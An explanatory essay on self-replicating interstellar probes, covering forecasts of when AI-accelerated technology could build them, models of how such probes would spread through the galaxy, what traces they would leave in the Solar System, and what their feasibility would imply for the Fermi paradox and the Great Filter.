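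The date when self-replicating machines become possible depends on how fast AI would speed up physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years' worth of progress at the human pace laboratories would make each year once AI did all their intellectual work. She describes three views. Some people expect centuries of progress within months, weeks or days, once AI has finished improving its own software. Others expect this to take years, because AI would first need robots and new factories. Sceptics expect the pace to rise modestly or not at all.

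Nobody has estimated how much more research an interstellar probe needs, but suppose it is 200 years' worth at the human pace. If AI achieves 100 years of progress per year, the probe is two years away. At ten years of progress per year it is 20 years away, and at the present pace it is 200. People who agree on the date of AGI can therefore disagree by almost two centuries about when the probe will be possible.

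Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, hosts a question by the user Jgalt (2020), *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* In November 2025 the combined forecast of 83 people was 10 per cent. In an older record, with 81 forecasters, the median was also 10 per cent and the average was 13.8 per cent, so a minority gave much higher odds. All these figures predate the AI progress of 2026. Nine people also forecast the average speed of the fastest probe launched by 2200, assuming that one is launched and reaches another star within 100,000 years. Their median was 12 per cent of the speed of light, which is also the cruising speed of Freitas's 1980 design.

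As of November 2025, 46 forecasters on the same site put the chance that a Dyson swarm will be under construction five years after AGI at 0.3 per cent (will_aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*). A Dyson swarm is a vast fleet of solar collectors around the Sun, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg would build out of Mercury.

On another Metaculus question, forty people put the chance at 0.8 per cent that, five years after AGI, any spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth. Voyager 1 is about one light day away, so a craft near the speed of light would pass it in little more than a day, and one at 1 per cent of that speed would pass it in a little over three months. If Cotra is right about spacecraft and somebody launches one promptly, this forecast is far too low.

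Some of the gap may come from definitions. Cotra points out that people with very early dates for AGI often have a weaker system in mind, which makes the time from AGI to radical change look longer. The Metaculus forecasts of energy use suggest there is also a real difference. Twenty-eight forecasters expected humanity to use 422,000 terawatt-hours a year five years after AGI, about 2.7 times what it uses now. At that rate, energy use would double every three and a half years, much slower than the yearly doubling that Binder and Davidson and Hadshar consider possible after full automation.

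The only other dated forecast for self-replication in space comes from a play-money prediction market, *Will a self-replicating space probe capable of exploring and utilizing resources...*. In March 2025 the market stood at 8 per cent for such a probe existing by 2040. This is very weak evidence, because so little had been traded that one or two people could have moved the figure.

### Arguments about the AI, and about the machine

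Most of these forecasters argue about how capable AI will become, but hardly any work out how difficult it would be for an AI of a given ability to build a self-replicating machine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Denain and Ho, makes this criticism and proposes a way to estimate the difficulty.

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
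2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each needs and what robots they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho think economic forecasts cannot predict when AI could make self-replicating machines possible, because even a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether people had reached the stars. They call comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies weak evidence. Armstrong and Sandberg's analysis of the physics of a replicating probe comes close to what Denain and Ho want, but it lacks explicit assumptions about AI. Denain and Ho could think of only one public example that includes such assumptions, Binder's design for a solar power system.

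Denain and Ho argue that people can sometimes design future technology on paper, despite the objection that they are bad at it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. But they are asking only whether a plausible engineering path exists for a given amount of skill and equipment, which is a less demanding question than when it will happen.

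Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho answer with a lower bound on what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as top experts could build a self-replicating probe within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed, but forecasters would know which obstacle it had to overcome and could argue about that.

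Critics who build hardware expect physical production to limit the pace. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, a reply to a later scenario by the AI Futures Project, geohot (2026) draws on work at comma, a company that ships a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, components warp in the oven, and a device fails after 20 minutes for no clear reason. Shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, regardless of how intelligent the buyer is. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, adds that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time.

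The effect of such delays is easy to calculate:

project time = thinking time ÷ speed-up in thinking + waiting time

If a project would take people ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for parts and tests, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in about four years and three weeks. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another three weeks. A lunar chip process that needed 20 rounds of trial production, one after another at three months each, would take five years to develop no matter who designed it.

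A capable AI might also shorten the delays by needing five rounds instead of 20, or by running several at once. It could also design machines that avoid slow processes, as Ellery hopes to do by replacing chips with vacuum tubes. The critics are right that intelligence does not eliminate delays, but they have not shown that the delays add up to decades. Delivery and construction delays lengthened Binder's doubling time only slightly, but he was modelling an industry that already knows how to make everything it needs. Inventing a new kind of machine could involve much longer delays, and nobody has added them up for a self-replicating factory. geohot expects machines to eventually succeed humanity and thinks space suits them better than it suits people, so his disagreement is about how fast this will happen.

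### An early chain and a late one

The table adds up the stages twice. The early chain uses optimistic forecasts where they exist, and the late chain uses Lee's. Values marked as assumptions are illustrative, chosen to show how the total varies.

| Stage | Early | Source of the early date | Late | Source of the late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | End of 2027 | Forecast: Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | 2036 | Assumption: Lee would not be surprised by AI with the necessary mental abilities within ten years |
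| Robots that can do industrial work | End of 2029 | Assumption: two years after AGI | 2056 | Assumption: 20 years before the next stage, the slow end of Lee's range for mass production |
| Industry that needs no people | Early 2031 | Forecast: Cotra thinks it possible within five years | 2076 | Forecast: Lee's median of 50 years |
| Self-replicating industry in space | 2034 | Assumption: three years | 2136 | Assumption: 60 years, as in Metzger and colleagues' lunar plan with slow printers |
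| Interstellar launch | 2036 | Assumption: two years | 2236 | Assumption: 100 years |

The chains end 200 years apart. The date of AGI accounts for about eight of those years, and the robots and factories on Earth account for another 37. The remaining 155 come from the two stages in space, where every number is an assumption. Other assumptions would change the split, but better forecasts of AGI would not remove most of the uncertainty about when the probe could be built.

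The evidence gets weaker with each step from AGI to interstellar launch. For AGI, forecasters can extrapolate measured trends, even if they disagree about how. For robots, they have production figures and demonstrations of simple tasks, but no agreed measure of when a robot is good enough. They can use economic data to estimate how fast a fully automated industry could grow, but the date of full automation is a matter of judgement. For industry in space they have only untested designs, and for interstellar launch they have little more than calculations from physics.

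Adding up the typical time for each stage also gives too early a date if some stages could take very long. Suppose each of five stages independently takes one, three or 20 years, with equal probability. Adding the middle values gives 15 years, but the total is 15 years or less only if no stage takes 20, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent. Real stages are not independent, because very capable AI would speed up all of them. This makes both very short and very long totals more likely.

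The early chain would finish 14 years before the 2050 deadline in Jgalt's question, but it is not a prediction, because it needs several optimistic numbers to all prove correct. The late chain is not the latest possible outcome, because Lee gives some weight to "never". An intermediate case starts with Erdil's 2040 date for full automation, then adds 12 years for the six two-year generations of Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry and two years for the launch. It ends in 2054, four years after the deadline.

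## Whether older probes would have reached us, and whether we would know

We don't know whether or when humans will launch a von Neumann probe, but an older civilisation could have launched one billions of years ago. Tipler thought that copies of such a probe would have reached the Solar System by now and that we would have seen them. Simple arithmetic supports his claim that they would have arrived. Whether we would have seen them depends on what kind of probe arrived. We also have to guess, in part, at the motives that would lead a civilisation to launch such probes at all.

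### How long a crossing takes

Replicating probes spread in hops from star to star. The moving edge of the region they have reached is called the expansion front. If each hop covers h light years, the probes fly at a fraction v of the speed of light, and each stop to build copies lasts T years, the front advances h light years every h ÷ v + T years. Crossing a distance of D light years therefore takes

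crossing time = D ÷ v + (D ÷ h) × T

The first term is flying time and the second is building time. Crossing the Milky Way's 100,000 light years takes 1 million years of flying at a tenth of light speed and 10 million at a hundredth, regardless of the length of each hop. The table gives the total times, including building, in millions of years.

| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Hop | 100 years per stop | 1,000 years per stop | 10,000 years per stop |
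|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 light years | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 100 light years | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 light years | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| 1% | 100 light years | 10.1 | 11 | 20 |

Building takes up most of the time to cross the galaxy when each stop lasts longer than the flight between stops. A hop of 10 light years at a tenth of light speed takes a century, so stopping for 1,000 years each time raises the crossing time from 1 million years to 11 million. Building matters little under the assumptions in the mathematician Martin Barlow's 2012 paper, *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, which are a hundredth of light speed, hops of 100 light years and 1,000 years per stop. Each flight then takes 10,000 years, and the front moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' own speed. The probes explore the whole galaxy in roughly 10 million years and about 1,000 generations.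 Barlow contrasts this with an estimate of about 100 million years for probes that fly ten times faster but cannot copy themselves.

Even in the slowest case in the table, crossing the galaxy takes about 1 per cent of its age. With hops of 10 light years, a crossing has 10,000 stops, so each stop would have to last about a million years to make the crossing take 10 billion years.

The galaxy is old enough for probes to have visited every star in it, which is harder than crossing it. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that one settled system becomes 100 billion after about 36 doublings, which leaves enough time even if each system sent out a new probe only once in 270 million years. They also include the motion of the stars, which drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second and carry any settlements with them. The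 fastest stars alone would spread settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, so the crossing would take no longer than that, whatever the probes' speed or range.

William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated in 1981 that filling the galaxy could take longer than its age. They assumed that only crowded planets send out settlers and that long-lived civilisations have slow population growth. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note the objection that emigration to other stars could hardly relieve overcrowding, so population pressure is a poor explanation for leaving. It applies even less well to machines that copy themselves on arrival.

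In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a civilisation travelling steadily at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Any explanation of the silence that relies on travel therefore needs a reason why the spread would stop or leave gaps.

### Why the spread might stop

In 1998 Geoffrey Landis used percolation theory, the mathematics of how fluids seep through porous material, to propose a reason why a spreading civilisation might not have reached us. In his model, each new colony has a fixed probability of being able to found more colonies, and the others never do. A colony can reach only its nearest neighbours, about five by Landis's estimate. If the probability is too low, every civilisation ends up enclosed by colonies that don't expand. If it is high enough, a civilisation can spread without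 limit, but it still leaves pockets of unvisited stars surrounded by colonies that don't expand, and the Earth might be in one of them.

Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, gives the critical probability as about 0.312 for stars on a cubic grid, where each has six neighbours. Landis used one third, just above that value. Cartin ran a similar model on the real positions of known stars within about 130 light years of the Sun, and considers it an open question whether such voids can explain the silence.

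The voids last only if every colony surrounding them survives and keeps its values for ever. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, simulated Landis's model with a probability of one third and found that the expansion halted once colonies that stayed at home had trapped every active one. When he let colonies die after a while and others resettle their sites, the expansion filled the grid. The same happened when he gave each colony a 1 per cent chance per time step of switching between travelling and staying at home.

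Barlow objects that five neighbours are too few. About 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years of the Sun, and a working factory could send probes to many of them. If a third of new colonies send out probes of their own, the chance that a colony founds none that do is 13 per cent with five targets and about one in 600 million with 50. Barlow's colonies also stay in radio contact, so they could notice an unexplored region and send more probes there.

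Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found a subtler way for the Earth to escape notice. In their model only some planetary systems are suitable for settlement, and each settlement eventually dies. After the front has passed, the galaxy settles into a balance:

share of suitable systems occupied = 1 − (time needed to found a new settlement ÷ lifetime of a settlement)

If a settlement lasts a million years and takes 500,000 years to find and settle an empty system, half the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If it lasts less than 500,000 years, it usually dies out before founding another. The simulations also produced clusters of neighbouring systems that kept resettling one another in the middle of large empty regions. With 3 per cent of systems suitable and settlements lasting a million years, Earth had roughly a 10 per cent chance of going unvisited for at least the last million years.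 In a run in which only a few clusters survived, the chance was 89 per cent.

These results break Hart's link between the absence of visitors and the absence of civilisations, at least for living settlers. They are much weaker for self-replicating probes, because the gaps arise when travellers have a short range and few places to go. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues assumed a range of 10 light years, at which their formula implies that settlers can reach practically all suitable systems near the Sun if at least 38 per cent of systems are suitable. The requirement drops to 5 per cent at 20 light years and to 0.04 per cent at Barlow's 100. Settlers may need a rare kind of planet, but a probe needs only raw materials and energy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects most stars in the galaxy's disc to have planetary bodies a probe could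 mine.

The chance of no visits falls over periods longer than a million years. If visits come at random and at a steady rate, a 10 per cent chance of no visits in one million years becomes 1 per cent over two million and one in 10 billion over ten million. An 89 per cent chance becomes 31 per cent over ten million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect longer simulations to preserve a wider range of outcomes than this rule gives, because settlements cluster. Still, gaps between settlements explain why there are no visitors now much better than why there were none in the past.

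Probes could also stop because their makers told them to. In Barlow's scheme, the colonies nearest the Earth request permission every century to continue, and they shut the project down after 1,000 years without an answer. If humans lasted another 100,000 years, such probes would explore a region only about 900 light years in radius. Barlow's formula implies that if a new civilisation arose every million years, each would have to keep exploring for about 5 million years before their regions covered most of the galaxy. Probes that need permission to continue therefore leave large gaps unless their makers are very long-lived, but this limit does not apply to probes that carry on without instructions.

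### Copying errors and hunting probes

In 2015 Axel Kowald suggested that probes fail because of an error catastrophe, in which mistakes build up with each generation until the copies no longer work. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes would prevent this, and a rough calculation supports him. NASA's design for a lunar factory needed a description of 272 billion bits. If copying gets one bit in a billion wrong, each new description contains about 272 new errors, and after 1,000 generations the total is about 272,000. If instead every probe carries three copies of the description and, for each bit, uses the value that at least two of them share, an error survives only if two copies have an error in the same bit. If failures are independent, the chance of any error surviving in 1,000 generations is about 0.08 per cent.

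Physical parts are harder to protect, because a worn machine tool makes a slightly less accurate copy of itself. Ellery proposes that each generation measure and recalibrate its equipment. A probe could check lengths against a known wavelength of light, which is the same at every star, so it need not inherit errors from its parent's worn tools. Nobody has yet shown a machine keeping its precision over many generations of copying.

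Copying errors might also produce probes that hunt other probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised this possibility in 2005 and argued that the hunters would reduce the number of probes and slow their spread. Taking apart a finished probe might well use less energy than mining and refining the same metals from rock.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether probes that hunt other probes could explain the silence. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Prey multiply until they run short of resources or predators destroy them, and predators multiply in proportion to what they catch. Forgan placed predator and prey probes on a network of 500 stars and let them travel between neighbours. In his basic case, each star has resources for 20,000 prey, and the equations for a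 single star settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. With other settings, the numbers rose and fall over millions of years, but many settings left large, stable populations of prey. Forgan concluded that hunting does not reduce the number of probes enough to explain the silence. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, corrected some of his assumptions and reached the same conclusion.

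The predators are self-replicating machines too, so finding one near the Sun would be as much evidence of an alien civilisation as finding its prey. Wiley adds that predators would rarely catch the front of the expanding probes. They first appear behind it and also have to stop to copy themselves, so they cannot overtake probes that are already heading the other way. They could keep the original probes out of the region beyond them, but a handful of civilisations starting from different places would probably reach the regions that one another's probes could not.

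*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues more generally that probes, like species, would face many threats to their survival, so most lineages would not get far. It accepts that some might spread widely. A designer could also plan for the losses. If nine probes in ten fail, each successful one has to launch more than ten for the lineage to keep growing, and Barlow's factories could launch thousands.

### Whether anyone would launch them

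Sagan and Newman gave the best-known argument that nobody would launch such probes in a 1983 reply to Tipler. They thought that self-replicating probes were inherently dangerous, because a fault could remove the limits their makers had set on copying. Without those limits, 150 doublings would turn one machine into about 10⁴⁵. As Ellery summarises their case, the probes would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations and then turn on one another. On this argument, a civilisation wise enough to build the machines would choose not to.

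One reply is that engineers could build in limits, as Tipler had already suggested. Wiley proposes a check that would stop a faulty copy from ever starting work. He also points out that a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions as there are stars to visit, and many people never get cancer. This suggests that error rates could be kept low, but a runaway probe would have billions of years to spread. Barlow would cap the number of copies and generations. After exploring the first million systems, he would send most stars a simple explorer that could not reproduce, cutting the number of full copies about a thousandfold. Even a system that launched 10,000 probes would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets. These designs answer most of Sagan and Newman's worry if the limits hold, so the worry applies most strongly to careless launches.

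The other reply, which Hart gave to explanations of this kind, is that one exception is enough to defeat them. Forgan argues that civilisations are not unified, and that once technology is advanced enough, a very small group could launch probes despite a ban. Enforcing a ban across the galaxy would be harder still, because an order travelling at the speed of light takes 100,000 years to cross it. Jason Wright and colleagues call the assumption of a single shared motive the "monocultural fallacy".

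The possibility of an exception matters more the more civilisations there have been. If each has a 99 per cent chance of never launching, the chance that nobody launches is 90 per cent with ten civilisations and 0.004 per cent with a thousand. Wiley's own estimate also depends on this number. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, colonies included, by the share that launch probes, the number of missions each sends and the share of the galaxy each mission reaches. His most cautious figures are 100,000 societies, 10 per cent, one mission and 1 per cent, which put 100 probes in the Solar System. With only ten societies, the same calculation gives one chance in a hundred of even one probe here. Wiley's result is therefore strong evidence against a crowded galaxy with no probes, but weak evidence against a galaxy that has had few civilisations.

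If Sagan and Newman are right about the danger, the civilisations most likely to launch probes are those that can keep them under tight control. Their probes would take little material, make few copies and perhaps shut down afterwards, which would make them harder to detect. Ivliev's quiet expansion is one version of this.

### Probes we could not have missed

A probe with no limit on copying would have taken the asteroid belt apart. The belt weighs about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, so a 10-tonne factory would match its mass after 58 doublings. That takes 58 years at one doubling a year, and about 3,000 years at the 52-year doubling time of Freitas's cautious 1980 design. A shortage of some element might have stopped the growth sooner, but only after the machines had dug through much of the belt.

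The asteroid belt, the Moon and Saturn's rings still exist, so no runaway replicator has operated here for more than a few thousand years at any time since the Solar System formed. This evidence is unusually good because it does not depend on a careful search, and because nothing would have rebuilt the asteroids if a replicator had consumed them.

Large but limited works would stay visible for a much shorter time. Ellery describes a 10-tonne seed on the Moon that builds two copies of itself every six months, as does every copy. The number of factories triples each time, reaching about 1.5 million in six and a half years, in a band a kilometre wide around the edges of the dark lava plains. No such band exists today, but Ellery estimates that small impacts would destroy and bury surface structures within 40 to 80 million years on average, and within about 300 million years for the toughest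 materials. The bare lunar surface is therefore only weak evidence against factories that stopped working before the last few per cent of the Moon's history. Deep mines would last longer, as craters do, but after a billion years of impacts the two might look alike.

### Probes we could have missed

Freitas's objection of 1985, that the observational record does not support Tipler's argument, applies mainly to smaller things. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, tried to measure how much difference the searches so far should make. They assumed that an exploratory probe would be 1 to 10 metres across and estimated what share of each place people had examined closely enough to find it. If an artefact was as likely as not to be there before the search, then afterwards

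probability that there is none = 1 ÷ (2 − share searched)

| Place | Share searched | Probability of no artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface and near-Earth space | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| Moon | At most 50% | At most 67% |
| Mars | At most 10% | At most 53% |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | At most 0.1% | 50% |

Searching a thousandth of the asteroid belt barely changes the probability. The even starting odds are only a convenience, and the shares searched are rough judgements. Those shares may be too high, because Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu concede that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder look alike in pictures taken from lunar orbit.

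However, a probe built to replicate would need more equipment than one built only to observe. Freitas's design had a 443-tonne seed growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, and NASA's proposed lunar factory would have begun as a disc 120 metres across. While on the Moon's surface, equipment this large would be much easier to spot than a 1-metre probe, though perhaps not in the asteroid belt.

Ellery thinks that maps of the Earth and Moon are already good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, though not buried ones. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields are more cautious in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026), where they say that nobody has yet set a numerical limit on surface artefacts for any body in the Solar System. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken more than two million detailed images of the Moon, and the best camera at Mars resolves details as small as 30 centimetres.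 But images can rule out artefacts only if they have been examined, so Henrique and colleagues have the stronger position.

Searching lunar images for probes is becoming easier. Henrique and colleagues describe a machine-learning program that looked for anything unusual in the images without being shown examples first. The program found the Apollo 17 lander, along with fresh impacts and volcanic pits. Running such a program over the whole archive would replace the vague impression that the Moon is empty with a measured limit on the number of objects above a certain size.

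Probes near the Earth would be hard to tell apart from human satellites and debris. Villarroel and Mattsson (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, propose avoiding this problem by searching photographs taken before Sputnik's launch in 1957 for flashes from shiny objects. They also suggest looking inside the Earth's shadow, where satellites reflect no direct sunlight.

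Old probes, like small ones, would be hard to find. Vidal and colleagues cite a study that found that artefacts on Earth more than about 4 million years old are unlikely to turn up, because erosion and the movement of continents destroy them. That is about a thousandth of the planet's history, so if a probe landed here at a random moment in that history and then broke down, the chance that it landed recently enough to be found is about one in a thousand. Dead objects on the Moon would last many times longer, and *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes sifting a cubic metre of its soil for microscopic ones. Grains that small can drift between the stars, so they could come from civilisations that never sent a probe here.

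### What replicating probes would leave behind

Ellery asks what traces a probe would leave if it had mined and manufactured in the Solar System and then moved on. In 2022 he suggested that clay deposits on asteroids might be industrial waste, but by 2025 he had concluded that asteroid processing would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. It would make sense for a self-replicating machine to waste little, because digging up material takes energy. The treatments Ellery expects would turn common minerals into clays, silica and magnetite, which also form naturally. Refining nickel and iron as gases would leave no slag. Broken machines would be worth recycling. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, so a mined one might look much like the rest. Porcelain insulators would be unmistakable if someone found them.

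Ellery considers the Moon a better base than an asteroid because its gravity makes materials easier to handle. A factory there would need power through the two-week night, and he proposes nuclear reactors that run on lunar thorium. A reactor uses up thorium and leaves other elements behind, including neodymium-144 and barium-137, so the ratio of thorium to either would be abnormal near an old one. Scientists used similar evidence to discover a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon that had run 1.8 billion years ago. The uranium there contained too little of the isotope that reactors burn.

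This is the most useful idea on Ellery's list because an isotope ratio can outlast any building, but it would be hard to test. His 1.5 million factories would burn nearly 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. Over six and a half years, they would use about three parts in a billion of the roughly 10 trillion tonnes in the lunar crust. Ellery expects industry on this scale to leave a widespread signature, but the total is so small that investigators would probably have to sample places where the waste had stayed concentrated. A civilisation that used solar power would leave no such trace.

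Refuelling would be even harder to detect. Ellery calculates that a fusion-powered probe able to stop at its destination would take about 760,000 tonnes of helium-3 from Jupiter. We would have to measure the planet's helium-3 to about one part in a trillion to notice the loss.

His most speculative proposal is that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the materials it used. The gift, perhaps a machine that can build other machines, would be among metal deposits that only a spacefaring species would mine. This proposal assumes that extraterrestrials share a human sense of fair trade, and it cannot be disproved until people have dug up much of the Moon.

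Ellery's analysis does count somewhat against probes that are still working here. He expects watching probes to need repairs every few centuries, which would require materials from the Moon and equipment to launch them. No such equipment is visible, which he thinks may mean there are no working sentinels, although a probe could also rebuild its factories whenever it needed them. This evidence does not apply to dormant or broken probes, because they need no repairs.

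Small or dormant probes can easily explain the silence if only a few lineages ever came, but less well if many did, because every lineage must have kept its copying under control. Suppose one lineage in a hundred loses control. The chance that none did is 90 per cent if ten lineages have reached the Solar System, but only 5 per cent if 300 have. The intact asteroid belt therefore limits how many lineages have come here, even if some of their probes remain in the Kuiper belt.

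## What the silence would mean if self-replicating machines prove easy to build

If people build a self-replicating machine within the next few decades, as the more optimistic forecasts allow, the silence will still need an explanation. It depends on what has happened across the whole galaxy, and the first such machine on Earth may not be the first anywhere.

### New on Earth, or new in the galaxy

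The absence of self-replicating machines on Earth until recently explains only why nobody has met a probe that humans built. The same absence across the whole galaxy would explain the silence completely, but human history is evidence only about the Earth. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery cites an estimate that stars in the part of the galaxy suited to life are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun. If a species evolved at Earth's pace around a star of that age, Barlow's probes would have had time to explore the galaxy 180 times over.

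A short calculation shows how unlikely it is that other civilisations' probes are only now on their way. Suppose that civilisations have launched waves of probes at a steady average rate, that every wave eventually reaches every star, and that we would have noticed if one had ever reached the Solar System. Then

probability of no arrivals = e^(−launch rate × length of the period)

The Solar System is almost 5 billion years old. If waves were launched at a rate of 0.6 per billion years, about three would have arrived in that time, and the chance of none arriving would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent. Since none has arrived, we can be 95 per cent confident that the launch rate is below about 0.6 per billion years. If a wave takes 10 million years to cross the galaxy, the expected number on their way now is less than 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so on these assumptions the chance that even one is coming is less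 than one in a hundred.

This limit depends on how long the traces of an arrival would last. The intact asteroid belt is evidence against runaway replicators arriving at any time in the past 5 billion years, but the traces of restrained probes would wear away. For any kind of trace, the upper limit on the number of waves now under way is three times the crossing time divided by how long the trace would survive.

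| Evidence of an arrival | Period it covers | Highest launch rate per billion years | Most waves to expect on their way now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumed asteroid belt | 5 billion years | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| The toughest structures on the Moon's surface | 300 million years | 10 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary structures on the Moon's surface | 80 million years | 38 | 0.4 |
| Artefacts on the Earth | 4 million years | 750 | 7.5 |

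The silence therefore almost rules out approaching waves of uncontrolled replicators. It is consistent with several approaching waves of small, careful probes, but only because hundreds of earlier waves could also have passed through without our finding out.

### A galaxy that may only recently have become safe

The calculation assumes that civilisations could have launched probes at any time in the past 5 billion years. If something prevented them all from doing so until recently, the lack of early arrivals would be poor evidence about probes launched since then.

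In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, Annis proposed that gamma-ray bursts did this. A gamma-ray burst is a flash of radiation, about ten seconds long, that astronomers can detect from across the observable universe. Annis started from about 300 bursts a year among a billion galaxies, or an average of one per galaxy every 3 million years. He expected bursts to become rarer as galaxies age and estimated that the Milky Way now has one about every 220 million years.

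Annis then assumed that each burst kills most land life throughout the galaxy. The atmosphere would block the gamma rays, but the rays could destroy ozone, and losing half of it would let through 50 times as much of the ultraviolet light that most disrupts proteins. He estimated that land animals need about 200 million years to evolve intelligence. No species had that long when bursts came every few million years, but the gaps are now long enough that intelligence could be appearing in many places at roughly the same time. Annis compared this to a phase transition, as when water freezes once it is cold enough. He thought it likely that a few new civilisations were already spreading and that the galaxy would be full in another 100 million years.

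The idea's obvious weakness is its assumption that bursts are lethal, but the timing is a problem too. On Annis's figures, the average gap between bursts a billion years ago was about 150 million years, and roughly a quarter of gaps would have lasted more than 200 million. If intelligence takes 200 million years to evolve, about five earlier gaps in the galaxy's history should have been long enough. If it takes 400 million years, the expected number falls below one, and the idea works much better. Annis considered 400 million years, which is how long Earth has had land animals, but rejected it as an overestimate.

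*Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) extends the idea from bursts to other catastrophes that affect much of the galaxy. The date of the transition then depends on which kind does the most damage.

If the transition happened 10 million years ago, the silence would be consistent with three waves now on their way. If it happened a million years ago, the silence would set almost no limit on the number of waves, since few probes could have arrived yet.

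Fast replicators make it less plausible that other civilisations started too late to have crossed the galaxy. In Annis's model, a civilisation takes 100 million years to cross it. Suppose three other civilisations reached the launching stage at random times in the past 200 million years. The chance that all three did so in the last 100 million, too late to have finished crossing, is one in eight. If their probes need only 10 million years, all three must have started in the last 10 million, and the chance is one in 8,000. The easier it is to build and send probes, the closer together the civilisations' start dates would have to be.

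### Learning that replicators are feasible

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that self-replicating probes are feasible, and an even chance that many civilisations have arisen in the galaxy. If both are true, there is only a 5 per cent chance that we would see no sign of probes; otherwise, we would certainly see none. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

| Probes feasible | Many civilisations | Before considering the silence | Chance of silence | After considering the silence |
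|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 100% | 32.8% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 100% | 32.8% |
| No | No | 25% | 100% | 32.8% |

The silence alone lowers the probability that many civilisations exist from 50 per cent to 34 per cent, the sum of the two rows in which they do. It lowers the probability that probes are feasible by the same amount.

Suppose an engineer now proves that probes are feasible. That eliminates the last two rows and leaves 34.4 percentage points. Many civilisations exist in only 1.6 of those points, so their probability falls to about 5 per cent. It falls even though the engineer has learned nothing about other planets, because most of it came from the possibility that none of the civilisations could build probes. A proof that probes are impossible would instead have returned the probability to 50 per cent.

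The size of the change depends on the starting assumptions. Each row of the next table alters one of them.

| Assumption changed | Many civilisations, given the silence | Many civilisations, once probes prove feasible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| 50% chance of silence if both are true | 43% | 33% |
| 90% chance of silence if both are true | 49% | 47% |
| Many civilisations 90% likely at the start | 83% | 31% |
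| Many civilisations 10% likely at the start | 6% | 0.6% |
| Feasible probes 90% likely at the start | 13% | 5% |

If probes are so hard to detect that we would probably miss them, learning that they are feasible barely strengthens the silence as evidence against other civilisations. Someone who already expected them to be feasible also learns less, because that person has already taken most of that evidence into account.

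The example leaves out a possibility that many writers on the Fermi paradox take seriously, which is that many civilisations arise but none launch probes, perhaps because they die out or choose to stay at home. Suppose this possibility has a starting probability of 10 per cent, the possibility that many civilisations arise and some would launch probes if they could has 40 per cent, and the other assumptions stay the same.

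| Case | At the start | Given the silence | Once probes prove feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no other civilisations | 50% | 62% | 81% |
| Many, and some launch if they can | 40% | 26% | 3% |
| Many, and all stop before launching | 10% | 12% | 16% |

The probability that all civilisations stop rises from 10 to 16 per cent. An empty galaxy remains five times as likely, because silence is certain in both cases. Building a replicator would make both explanations more likely, but it wouldn't help us tell which is true. For that we need other evidence about how life begins and how civilisations end.

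### The Great Filter

The Great Filter, named by the economist Robin Hanson, is whatever step or steps stop most lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads between stars. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the nine steps he listed, from a suitable star system to the colonisation of much of the visible universe. If the hardest step is one that humans have already passed, such as the origin of life, they have been lucky, but if it lies ahead, their prospects may be poor.

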